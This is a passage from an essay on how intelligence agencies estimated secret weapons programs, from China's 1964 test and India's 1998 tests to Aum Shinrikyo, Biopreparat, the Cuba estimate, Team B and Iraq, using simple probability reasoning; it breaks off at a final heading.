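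But the agencies doubted that China had enough material for a bomb. They thought the Baotou reactor had started up in late 1963 at the earliest and that a device would take at least 18 months more, so China could not test before mid-1965 unless it had a second source of material. They admitted that a test in 1964 was possible, but on balance expected it after the end of the year.

They called it "incongruous" to prepare a test site without a device nearly ready, but suggested that China might have started early because the site was so remote. They also noted that China's big programs often developed unevenly. This was reasonable, as the Soviet Union had a launch pad ready for the N1 at least 14 months before the rocket first flew.

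The state of the test site should still have made the agencies less confident that China was short of bomb material. They had photographed only about half of the places suitable for a reactor. An analyst might have given a 25% chance that China had a second source of material and could test that autumn. If China had a 70% chance of preparing the site by August in that case, and a 15% chance otherwise, the photographs of the site would raise the analyst's estimate from 25% to about 61%.

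In September 1964 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. Soviet engineers had helped the Chinese program until 1960, so the Soviet government knew more about it than most. CIA analysts still expected a test after the end of 1964, unless China had a reactor they had not found.

On 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned publicly that China might soon test a nuclear device. He mainly wanted to reduce the political shock. Some officials thought the test might come on 1 October, China's national day, but the intelligence agencies did not expect it then.

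CIA director John McCone may have trusted the photographs of Lop Nor more than his agency's own estimate. In *Memorandum for the Record*, McCone (1964) says that in mid-September he told Western European leaders to expect a test within 30 to 60 days, based on the progress at the site. He wrote this only after the test, when he had an obvious reason to remember the briefing favorably, but the leaders he had briefed could have contradicted him.

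China tested its device on 16 October. The White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) said that American instruments had confirmed the explosion and that it came as "no surprise". The claim was consistent with Rusk's warning, but the most recent formal estimate had predicted no test that year.

### Uranium in the Chinese debris

The larger surprise was evidence that the bomb might not have used plutonium. On 17 October McCone told the National Security Council that the Lanzhou plant would not operate for another two or three years. He thought China could have made enough plutonium if it had a second reactor at Yumen, which analysts suspected but had not confirmed. Two days later Glenn Seaborg, now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told congressional leaders that the bomb had probably used plutonium. The State Department's *Memorandum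 for the Record* (1964) notes that evidence from the debris challenged this conclusion later that day.

The device had used highly enriched uranium, and intelligence analysts struggled to explain where China had got it. They did not believe the Lanzhou plant had been running long enough to produce the uranium, knew of no other Chinese source, and found it hard to imagine that Moscow had supplied it. By late November the Defense Intelligence Agency had correctly concluded that it came from Lanzhou. According to Burr, the plant had begun producing weapons-grade uranium by late 1963.

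The August estimate was wrong about the source of the bomb's material as well as the date. The agencies had worried about a hidden reactor in a valley they had not photographed, but the uranium came from a plant they had already photographed and judged incomplete. Their calculation for Baotou may have been correct, but it did not apply to the bomb that China tested.

If the debris had contained plutonium, analysts would probably have decided that Baotou had started earlier than they thought, or that China had another reactor. They could have gone on believing for years that Lanzhou was unfinished, and so underestimated how many bombs China could build. At an American briefing a week after the test, Taiwanese officials worried that the uranium in the debris meant China could produce far more bomb material than anyone had estimated.

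### India's tests in 1998

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, and India tested only underground, where most of the debris stays trapped. Outsiders therefore relied mainly on photographs to predict an Indian test and on seismometers to detect one.

In 1995, American intelligence agencies spotted preparations for a nuclear test at India's Pokharan site. Washington protested, and India did not test. This was a much better warning than the agencies had given about the Soviet Union or China. But the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, reportedly showed Indian officials satellite imagery as part of the protest, which gave them a better idea of what to hide.

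In March 1998 the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) formed a government. Its election manifesto had promised to exercise India's option to acquire nuclear weapons. On 11 May India announced that it had exploded three devices, and on 13 May it announced two more. American intelligence had predicted neither set of tests.

One reason was that Indian crews hid their work and left far fewer visible signs than in 1995, so the test site looked much the same whether or not India was preparing a test.

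The agencies also paid the site too little attention. According to press reports at the time, a satellite photographed signs of final preparations a few hours before the first explosion, but the analysts who should have studied the pictures were not on alert and saw them too late to give a warning.

This inattention probably came from disbelief. India had not tested since 1974, so a forecast of "no test this month" had been right for almost 24 years, but such a forecast can't identify the month when a test will happen. A new government that had openly promised to acquire nuclear weapons was a reason to watch Pokharan more closely. Many American officials instead treated the promise as campaign talk and expected the BJP to be more cautious in office.

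The day after the first tests, the CIA's director, George Tenet, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. On 2 June, Jeremiah reported failures in both collection and analysis. Indian scientists had developed their program largely on their own, which made its test preparations harder to recognize, and the United States had too few human sources. Satellites were producing more photographs than the available analysts could examine. He also blamed an assumption, shared by intelligence officers and policymakers, that the BJP would behave as American politicians would.

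Jeremiah recommended coordinating intelligence collection better and using outside experts more systematically to challenge the agencies' assumptions, especially after a major change such as a new government. The advice about experts seems the most useful here. A specialist in Indian politics could have argued from public documents that the BJP meant what it said, and concealment at Pokharan would not have weakened that argument. However, Jeremiah had only three weeks, and because most of his report stayed secret, outsiders can't check how much weight he gave each failure.

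Detection after the tests also had limits. Seismic stations around the world recorded the explosions of 11 May, though many seismologists thought they were considerably smaller than India claimed. The stations found no signal from the two tests of 13 May, which India described as very small, so outsiders had little evidence of them beyond India's announcement.

### How long an error can last

A nuclear test limits how long some mistakes about a weapons program can last. Without the Soviet test, American analysts could have kept predicting until 1953 that the first Soviet bomb would come that year. The test and the filters that collected its fallout corrected them in less than a month. Three days after China's first bomb exploded, analysts gave up the belief that it would use plutonium. No single event could settle the missile gap in the same way, and that error lasted about four years.

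If a nuclear program has to end in a test explosion so large that outsiders would almost certainly detect it, each year without a detection is good evidence that the rival has not yet tested a bomb. But detecting a test comes too late to prevent the program from succeeding, because the rival already has a working weapon by the time debris reaches a filter.

Some programs can skip the test explosion. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first, because its physicists were confident that it would work. An outsider waiting for a test would have learned of that bomb only when it was used. Outsiders can infer very little about such a program from the absence of a test, and a mistaken estimate can last until someone defects, inspectors arrive or a document leaks. If there is a 10% chance of such a discovery each year, the error will last ten years on average,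 with a 35% chance of lasting longer.

AI research has no equivalent of a test explosion, so a wrong estimate of a developer's progress could last just as long.

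## Weapons work in ordinary-looking laboratories

Nuclear programs usually need large, distinctive plants and lead to a test explosion. A biological weapons program can do without either, because the equipment and skills that produce a vaccine can also produce a weapon. An ordinary-looking chemical plant can conceal chemical weapons work. For years, outsiders failed to recognize two such programs, one run by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, and the other by Biopreparat, a Soviet organization that officially made medicines.

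### From failed attacks to the Tokyo subway

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He came to preach that the world would soon end and that only his followers would survive. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) puts its Japanese membership at about 10,000 by 1995. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), an inquiry into the cult by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives a worldwide membership of 40,000 to 60,000 and assets of more than $1 billion. Aum passed off its chemical weapons plant as a shrine to the god Shiva. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) reports that the cult bought the plant's equipment over the counter.

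The best account of the weapons work, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), draws on interviews with several of the cult's members, including some on death row. Asahara ordered the first biological weapons after his candidates lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary election. That spring, the cult released large amounts of liquid near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases. The liquid was meant to contain botulinum toxin, a powerful nerve poison. Nobody fell ill and the police noticed nothing, probably because it contained little or no working toxin.

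On 29 June 1993, five residents of Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, complained of a foul smell from Aum's eight-story headquarters. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) records 41 complaints the following day, some of them about nausea and vomiting. Aum refused to let officials inspect the building, and the officials found no obvious danger outside. On 1 July neighbors saw mist coming from the roof, and 118 complaints came in. Environmental officials collected and refrigerated some of the dark fluid that had settled on the outside of the building. The next morning, under pressure from residents, Asahara agreed to stop and to vacate the building.

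The mist contained anthrax bacteria. Aum members later testified that they had hoped to start an epidemic that would lead to a world war and leave Asahara ruling the world. The public learned this only in May 1996.

Aum had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. On 27 June 1994, members released it in the city of Matsumoto, near a dormitory where three judges were staying. The judges were about to rule on a land dispute that Aum expected to lose. All three fell ill, and the court postponed its decision. The attack killed seven people at the time, or eight by later counts.

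On the morning of 20 March 1995, Aum members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Olson reports 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025) reports 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured.

### What the refrigerated sample could have shown

The fluid from Kameido stayed refrigerated for six years. In November 1999, after long negotiation, the local authorities let scientists test it for bacteria. Takahashi and colleagues grew anthrax from it and compared 48 colonies at eight genetic markers. All 48 were identical, and they matched a strain that Japanese vets gave livestock as a vaccine. This strain can't form the protective capsule that deadly anthrax has, and it is generally harmless to healthy people. The researchers also telephoned 39 medical practices serving the most exposed area, which had about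 7,000 residents. None of the doctors remembered a suspicious case.

If officials had run a basic test for bacteria in July 1993, they would have learned that Aum, a religious group, was spraying anthrax over a residential district. The harmless strain would have been weak evidence about Aum's ability, but the spraying would have been very strong evidence about its intentions, because the strain's use as a cattle vaccine gave no reason to spray it from a roof in Tokyo. Officials didn't run the test because they were investigating a bad smell and had no reason to suspect a weapon.

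### Why nobody connected the warnings

Several offices received warnings about Aum before the subway attack:

| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | An Aum badge in the home of Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who opposed the cult and had vanished with his wife and baby son | Kanagawa police | Little investigation of Aum |
| June and July 1993 | Smell and mist at Kameido | Tokyo environmental officials | Stored a sample |
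| April 1994 | A report from lawyers opposed to Aum about Asahara's statements on sarin | Kanagawa police | No surveillance, according to the lawyers |
| June 1994 | Sarin deaths near judges hearing a case against Aum | Nagano police | Suspected a local resident |
| July 1994 | A strong smell and dead plants near Aum's compound at Mount Fuji | Local police in Yamanashi | Left when Aum refused them entry |
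| August 1994 | An Aum affiliate's purchase of chemicals suitable for making sarin | Nagano police | Informed the National Police Agency |
| November 1994 | Sarin residue in soil near the compound | National Police Agency | Planned a search, then postponed it |

Most of these warnings were weak on their own. Suppose the odds that a strange religious group is making nerve gas are 1 to 1,000, and that the police forces of Kanagawa, Nagano and Yamanashi each hold one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Each force would reach a probability of about 1%, and could reasonably spend its time on other cases. An office with all three pieces of evidence would reach 50% if they were independent. The actual evidence was roughly independent, since it concerned a missing lawyer, a chemical purchase and a smell in three different places.

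The National Police Agency brought the evidence together, but slowly. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of the 2025 memoir by Takashi Kakimi, who ran the agency's criminal bureau, gives the dates. The smell near Mount Fuji spread on 9 July 1994. The agency heard about it only at the end of September, from the police of another prefecture, Kanagawa. It ordered soil samples on 7 October, and on 16 November its laboratory found the sarin residue, which, unlike a smell, had almost no innocent explanation.

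The police then took another four months to act. According to the Asahi Shimbun, they drew up a plan on 25 November to search Aum's buildings within two to three months. On 15 December senior officials discussed it for an hour and decided that a search was premature. In mid-March they set the search for 22 March, which turned out to be two days after the subway attack. Discovering the sarin had taken about half of the eight months between the leak and the attack, and better detection would have shortened only that half.

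The police delayed partly for practical reasons. They feared for their officers' lives, needed protective clothing from the military, and lacked the evidence to arrest anyone in the two kidnapping cases that were to justify the search. But Kakimi also told The Japan Times (2025) that "we didn't expect an attack". Aum was preparing to use sarin while the police were still building a criminal case against people who might have it. Six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so the cult may have known that a raid was coming.

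The division of police powers also hindered the investigation. Only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces could investigate Aum, because its known crimes had taken place in their areas. The Tokyo police had the most investigators and equipment, but officially had no Aum case until the cult kidnapped a man there in February 1995. The Kameido sample, stored untested in a refrigerator, was evidence of a much more serious crime in Tokyo in 1993. Testing it might have brought the Tokyo police into the investigation more than a year earlier.

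Legal caution also protected Aum, which was officially a religious corporation. Before 1945 the Japanese state had used its police against religious groups, and Vice reports that postwar police were reluctant to investigate them for fear of seeming to interfere with religious freedom. Time's *Japan's Prophet of Poison* gives the same sensitivity as one reason a raid in March 1995 took so long to arrange. But the police were willing to search a religious group if they had an ordinary crime to put on the warrant. In 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995), 1,000 officers raided 14 Aum chapters, officially over land deals and false license plates.

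No foreign agency was watching Aum closely either. A senior American law enforcement official told the Senate inquiry that "they weren't on our radar screen", although Aum had an office in New York. Australian authorities had a clue in September 1993, when two members pleaded guilty in Perth to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft. Intelligence agencies mostly looked for weapons programs run by hostile states, and Aum was a private group in a friendly country.

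The American analyst Kyle Olson, who later wrote the 1999 article, came close to predicting the subway attack. In January 1995 he suggested that terrorists had carried out the Matsumoto attack as a rehearsal and would strike the Tokyo subway next. He did not name Aum, though other commentators hinted at it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called his analysis of Matsumoto the most accurate. The prediction is impressive, but the subcommittee picked it out after the subway attack, and there is no count of similar predictions that failed.

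### Did Aum stay hidden because it failed?

The police could argue that Aum was hard to detect because it achieved so little. This is largely true of the biological attacks. Japanese doctors reported only four human cases of anthrax in the 1990s, so even a small cluster in Kameido would have caused alarm and given officials strong reason to test the fluid from the building next door.

Aum's incompetence reduced the evidence of harm, but it also created most of the evidence of secret work, which investigators need to find a program before it kills people. A competent group of the same size would probably have been harder to find, because it would not have filled a neighborhood with a foul smell or let a leak kill the plants outside its compound. Failed attacks also do not explain why police missed Aum after Matsumoto, where the attack worked. Police there spent valuable time on a resident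 whose household chemicals could not have produced the gas.

Danzig and colleagues point out that an observer who knew only about Aum's search for uranium would have thought the group malicious but basically harmless. One who saw only the chemical work would have thought it skilled and powerful, and one who saw only the biological work would have judged it somewhere in between. Even with cooperative insiders, the researchers had to correct their first edition, which reported that Aum's plant had produced a little sarin. In the second, they concluded that the cult had made its sarin in the laboratory and never got the plant to work.

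Police pressure slowed the cult, sometimes by accident. In the fall of 1990, officers arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities there. Bleek reports that Aum expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It returned to biological weapons only in 1992. In the months before the subway attack, fear of discovery also led the cult to destroy its purest sarin, which probably saved many lives.

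### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet program was much larger. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits all offensive biological work and took effect in 1975. By then Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat to develop biological weapons under civilian cover, alongside the armed forces' own laboratories. Biopreparat also made real vaccines and medicines, which made the cover convincing. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later said it had more than 30,000 staff.

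According to *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union*, a Soviet military institute developed an anthrax vaccine from 1935 and tested it on more than 2 million farm animals. The institute later made its vaccine strains resistant to antibiotics so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and the drugs together. Resistance would also be useful in a weapon, so an outsider who heard about resistant anthrax there could not have told which purpose it served. Overhead imagery would not have helped much, since such laboratories, like small centrifuge plants, can fit inside ordinary buildings.

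In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* traces the outbreak to Compound 19, a military plant where workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

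American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant and raised the matter publicly in March 1980. The Soviet Union blamed infected meat, which was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it this way. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the CIA on the outbreak, considered this explanation plausible for years. In 1988 Soviet doctors traveled to the United States to present it in detail. The outbreak alone did not show which explanation was right, and outsiders could not go and collect better evidence.

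That changed when the Soviet Union collapsed. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists had hidden notes and tissue samples from their autopsies that showed the victims had inhaled the bacteria. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 to find out where the victims had been when they were infected. The team interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped the victims' homes and workplaces.

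Meselson and his colleagues published the results in 1994 as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military plant to the edge of the city. Farther along the same line, animals had died in villages up to about 50 kilometers away. The wind had blown along this line on 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill.

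This was far better evidence than the outbreak itself. If a tenth of the city's people lived or worked in the strip, and meat sold throughout the city had caused the outbreak, the chance that ten unrelated victims would all come from the strip would be one in ten billion. A single shop selling bad meat could also produce a cluster, so the real likelihood ratio was smaller. But a shop would not explain why the cluster ran downwind from a military plant and into the countryside.

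Genetic analysis was less helpful at Sverdlovsk than at Kameido. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* found no sign of genetic engineering in the bacteria. A weapons plant can use a natural strain, so the result fits both a leak from a plant and a natural outbreak.

The outbreak also revealed very little about Biopreparat, because Compound 19 belonged to the military. Even if everyone had accepted the American explanation in 1980, it would have exposed one army plant and left the much larger civilian network hidden.

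### Pasechnik and Alibek

Human sources exposed Biopreparat's weapons work. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a large network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons, including plague. The British and American governments took his report to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and got permission for a visit.

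In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that seemed excessive for civilian work, but their hosts had prepared for the visit and insisted that the research was for vaccines and defense. The experts left more suspicious, but they had no proof because seeing the equipment did not establish what it was for.

Alibek, who had worked near the top of the program, defected to the United States in 1992 and described it. Some of his claims about particular weapons remain disputed, and he later built a career on his inside knowledge. But his account of Biopreparat's purpose and scale agreed with Pasechnik's, and Yeltsin's government admitted the same year that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

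Soviet officials were also wrong about the United States, which ended its offensive biological program in 1969. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he and his colleagues had assumed the program continued in secret. He stopped believing this only after touring American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991.

Aum's weapons program lasted about five years before the subway attack exposed it, and roughly a dozen members of the inner circle did its most sensitive work. Biopreparat was far larger, yet it stayed hidden for some 15 years, until Pasechnik defected. Its size did not attract attention, because people expect a large country to have a large medical industry. Under the simple leak model, one defector from 30,000 people in 15 years gives a rate of about 1 in 450,000 per person per year. That is a sixth of the rate for the Manhattan Project's five known spies.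 The true rate was higher, since Biopreparat began small and many of its employees did not know its purpose.

Aum also had an informant, a follower who gave the police a tip about the Sakamoto family, whom the cult had murdered in 1989. According to the review of Kakimi's book, a determined investigation of that case might have prevented the later killings. British officials took Pasechnik seriously enough to confront the Soviet government, but the Japanese police did not find the family's bodies until after the subway attack.

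## Mirror imaging and worst-case estimates

Soviet biological weapons officials assumed that the United States was secretly violating the Biological Weapons Convention, as they were. This mirror imaging made the United States look more dangerous than it was. Mirror imaging has often led American analysts to underestimate rivals, because they assumed foreign leaders were about as cautious as American ones. Worst-case estimates err only by overstating the threat. People trying to correct for mirror imaging often make worst-case estimates, and vice versa, and American estimates have alternated between the two.

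### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

In mid-July 1962 Soviet ships began delivering large quantities of arms to Cuba. By early September about 70 ships had arrived, at least three times as many as in the first half of the year. In a special National Intelligence Estimate on 19 September, the American agencies concluded that Moscow was helping Fidel Castro defend his government against an American attack. They judged that placing missiles in Cuba that could reach the United States would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date", and thought even a submarine base was more likely. Khrushchev had decided on the missiles by June, and the first ones had already reached Cuba. A U-2 photographed their launch sites on 14 October.

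Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He explained that his analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they reasoned from past Soviet caution and assumed that Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Cuba. He wrote that they missed the decision to deploy the missiles because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

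The evidence was poor. McCone, the CIA's director, later counted 3,500 reports from agents and refugees who claimed to have seen missiles, and considered only eight reasonably valid. Kent thought that at most three should have made analysts stop and think, and all of those arrived after the estimate. He also argued that Khrushchev's retreat in October showed that the analysts had judged the American reaction correctly. He was right about that, but the estimate also depended on Khrushchev judging it correctly.

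Smith (2007) points out in *The Perils of Analysis* that nobody had tested that assumption. Kent's analysts knew about mirror imaging, and Kent himself said the first rule of the job was to see the world through the rival's eyes. But in Smith's view, they imagined a Soviet leader who thought essentially like a Western one. Khrushchev expected that once the missiles were working, the United States would not dare to attack. The analysts had concluded that Moscow wanted to deter an invasion, but Kent admitted that they did not go on to argue that missiles might deter one better.

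Amy Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution (2012), criticizes American intelligence agencies for treating an unprecedented arms shipment to Cuba as more of the same. The agencies reasoned that a missile base would require conspicuously more Soviet personnel than the 4,000 they thought were there. There were 41,900, but the agencies did not learn this for another 25 years. They had chosen a good warning sign but overestimated their ability to detect it. They also said that Moscow had never put nuclear missiles in a satellite country, but the Soviet Union had secretly stationed some in East Germany for several months in 1959.

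McCone disagreed with his own analysts and suspected that the Soviets were installing antiaircraft missiles in Cuba to protect something more important. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* credits his pressure for more U-2 flights with finding the sites. One correct hunch is little evidence that his method was better, and the analysts' judgment of "unlikely" was defensible. The CIA's later reanalysis using Bayes' rule put the chance of missiles at only 25% in mid-September. Still, a 25% chance of nuclear missiles was a good reason to look harder, but officials were restricting U-2 flights that month because they feared losing a plane.

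### When a cautious plan is rational

Suppose that a secret program, if it exists, will cost an unprepared country 20 units, and that preparing costs 1 unit and prevents the whole loss. Preparing is worthwhile if:

probability × loss > cost of preparing

Suppose preparing for a rival's secret weapons program takes 1 unit of resources and would prevent a loss of 20 units if the program exists. The country should then prepare if the probability that the program exists is above 1/20, or 5%. At 10%, the expected loss from not preparing is 2 units, so the country should prepare even though the program probably doesn't exist. General Groves's caution about a German bomb made sense as a plan for the same reason.

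Now suppose that an analyst reports 80% instead of 10%, to make sure that officials act. They would have prepared anyway. But they may use the same figure to decide whether to bomb the rival's factories, which would also prevent the loss but would cost 10 units:

| Action | Cost | Worthwhile above | At the true 10% | At the reported 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Bomb the factories | 10 | 50% | No | Yes |

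The exaggeration did not improve the first decision and caused a serious mistake in the second. Analysts should therefore report the probability they actually believe and let officials set a different threshold for each action. Kent also objected that worst-case estimates would make readers either stop listening or panic.

### Who pays for each kind of error

Analysts have personal reasons to exaggerate. Kent remarked that congressional investigators would have "lean pickings" with an analyst who had predicted every danger. If a missed threat would hurt an analyst's career 20 times as much as a false alarm, the safest policy for the analyst is to warn whenever the probability is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Given 100 possible threats, each with a 10% chance of being real, the analyst would warn about all of them. About 90 of the warnings would be false, and taxpayers would bear most of the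 cost.

Military services also have a financial motive, because a larger threat justifies a larger budget. The Air Force, which dissented in favor of higher missile numbers, was also building missiles. In a statement attached to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), Senator Gary Hart wrote that the yearly estimate of Soviet nuclear forces could affect tens of billions of dollars in defense spending. The officers may have been sincere, since people who spend their careers preparing for a threat tend to take it seriously.

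Political pressure can also favor low estimates, for example when a government negotiating an arms treaty doesn't want to hear that the other side is cheating. But in the Cold War the incentives to exaggerate seem to have been stronger. Raymond Garthoff reports in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that American estimates often used worst-case judgments alongside the most likely ones, or in place of them.

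### Team B

After the missile gap, American agencies underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build, and by the mid-1970s critics were accusing them of complacency. In 1976 the CIA's new director, George H. W. Bush, let three panels of outsiders examine the secret evidence. The best known, usually called Team B, studied Soviet aims under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B's report, states that the panel's members had a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

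Team B called mirror imaging perhaps the gravest cause of the agencies' errors. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, and Team B thought analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. It thought those leaders believed they could fight and win one.

Team B's weakest reasoning concerned submarines. The United States kept many of its nuclear missiles on submarines, which were safe only as long as the Soviets couldn't find them. Soviet laboratories were spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, such as by sensing their magnetism or wakes. U.S. intelligence agencies had seen no such system in service and expected little success within ten years. Team B found the absence of a system "difficult to understand" after so much spending, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

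The spending was some evidence for a hidden system, but the failure to see one added nothing to it. Even if the Soviets could have hidden a system perfectly, seeing nothing would have left its probability unchanged. Team B had a stronger argument when it complained that the agencies had treated the chance of a Soviet breakthrough as practically zero. Some Soviet submarines did carry wake-detecting sensors, but no evidence has emerged that they could reliably find American missile submarines.

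Several of Team B's other judgments are specific enough to check:

| Judgment in 1976 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers built by early 1984 | 235 in 1984 | More than twice too high |
| The mobile SS-16 ICBM would go ahead and gain multiple warheads | The Soviet Union agreed in 1979 not to deploy it, and fielded few if any | Wrong |
| Soviet engineers were working on a tanker version of the Il-76 transport plane | The tanker entered service in the 1980s | Right |
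| The Soviet threat might peak in about 1980 to 1983 | No Soviet attack on the United States or its allies | Too vague to score |
| Civil defense could hold deaths in a nuclear war to an "acceptable level" | No nuclear war | Impossible to score |

The Soviets had just over 20 Backfires in service in 1976, so reaching 500 would have required about 65 new ones a year, but they built about 30. In 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, promised not to exceed that rate, which may explain part of the error. Anne Cahn, a former arms control official, later said that Team B's specific claims about weapons were all wrong. The tanker is an exception, but the errors on the Backfire and the SS-16 both exaggerated the threat.

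Team B did no better on Soviet intentions. After the Cold War, American researchers interviewed former Soviet officials. According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence* (2009), Soviet commanders thought they had to avoid nuclear war at "all costs", and a 1968 defense ministry study had found they could not win one even by striking first. Much of the pressure to build more weapons came from the defense industry, and American analysts mistook it for aggression. The History News Network adds that Soviet officials felt insecure even when they had more ICBMs than the United States. Retired officials have reasons to describe themselves as peaceful, but their account explains why the Soviets built so much and never attacked.

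Team B was probably right that Soviet leaders did not think like Americans, but wrong about what they thought. Analysts who avoid mirror imaging still need evidence of how the rival reasons. The CIA's draft internal memorandum *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) called Team B's criticism much too simple but its central theme nearly correct. Pipes defended the exercise in *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) praises it for exposing mirror imaging.

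Team B also doubted that economic weakness would limit Soviet forces much. The CIA's economists took that weakness more seriously, and in 1986 the agency's Soviet office tried to dissent from a National Intelligence Estimate's forecast of Soviet nuclear forces. The office argued that Mikhail Gorbachev could not pay for those forces and also revive the economy. This account comes from *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* by MacEachin, who ran the office at the time, but the Soviet collapse five years later supports the office's argument.

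### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies knew that Iraq wanted a nuclear bomb but missed most of what it was doing. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the Air Force's official study, records that the American target list had two nuclear sites when the bombing began. United Nations inspectors later found more than 20. Iraq had been separating uranium isotopes with large electromagnets, a Manhattan Project method that the United States had long ago abandoned as inefficient. Western analysts had paid little attention to it, probably because they would not have chosen it themselves.

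Eleven years later the agencies made the opposite error. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found only old, abandoned chemical munitions. It concluded that in 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons.

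Two official inquiries connected the errors. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence found that overreaction to earlier mistakes had influenced some assessments, creating a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become the accepted view. In 2005 an American presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and had treated missing evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception. Analysts also thought that activity at suspected chemical sites had increased, but they were seeing more of it partly because satellites were photographing the sites more often.

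The commission found no case of officials ordering analysts to change a judgment, though it acknowledged that the atmosphere did not encourage doubt. Mirror imaging probably also contributed. An American official with nothing to hide would have given the inspectors full access, so Iraq's evasions looked like guilt. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he still had the weapons. In this case, mirror imaging and worst-case thinking both made the threat look larger.

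### Do the proposed remedies work?

Agencies have tried to reduce these errors with rival teams, structured methods and numerical probabilities. In its 1978 review of Team B, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the two panels on technical questions had made a useful contribution through real exchanges with the agencies. It found the panel on Soviet aims less useful because the choice of members had determined the outcome in advance. It also found that the agencies had made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous outsiders. The committee recommended that panels include a range of views.

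Playing the part of an opponent seems less effective than disagreeing sincerely. Kent recalled an intelligence service that hired former communists to act as the Kremlin; they produced perfect Marxist solutions that no Soviet leader would have considered. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people had more original thoughts when they faced someone who really disagreed with them than when they faced someone playing devil's advocate. The participants were students, so the result may not carry over fully to intelligence work, but it supports the committee's advice to recruit people who hold different views.

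Smith recommends a structured method such as analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every explanation, marks which evidence conflicts with each, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, tested this method on 50 intelligence analysts. Those who had learned it were slightly less accurate than those who had not. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent, then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. The method probably would not have changed the Cuba estimate, because nearly all the evidence available by 19 September fitted either explanation.

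The evidence for numerical probabilities is stronger. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues examined almost 900,000 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by American intelligence and found that rounding the numbers to match vague phrases such as "likely" made them less accurate. In the same tournament, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. Most of the tournament's questions had public answers within a year or so, which gave forecasters feedback that analysts of secret programs rarely get. Even so, numbers would help keep estimates separate from plans, because a reader can see whether a worst case has a probability of 5% or 50%.

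### Did false beliefs drive the races?

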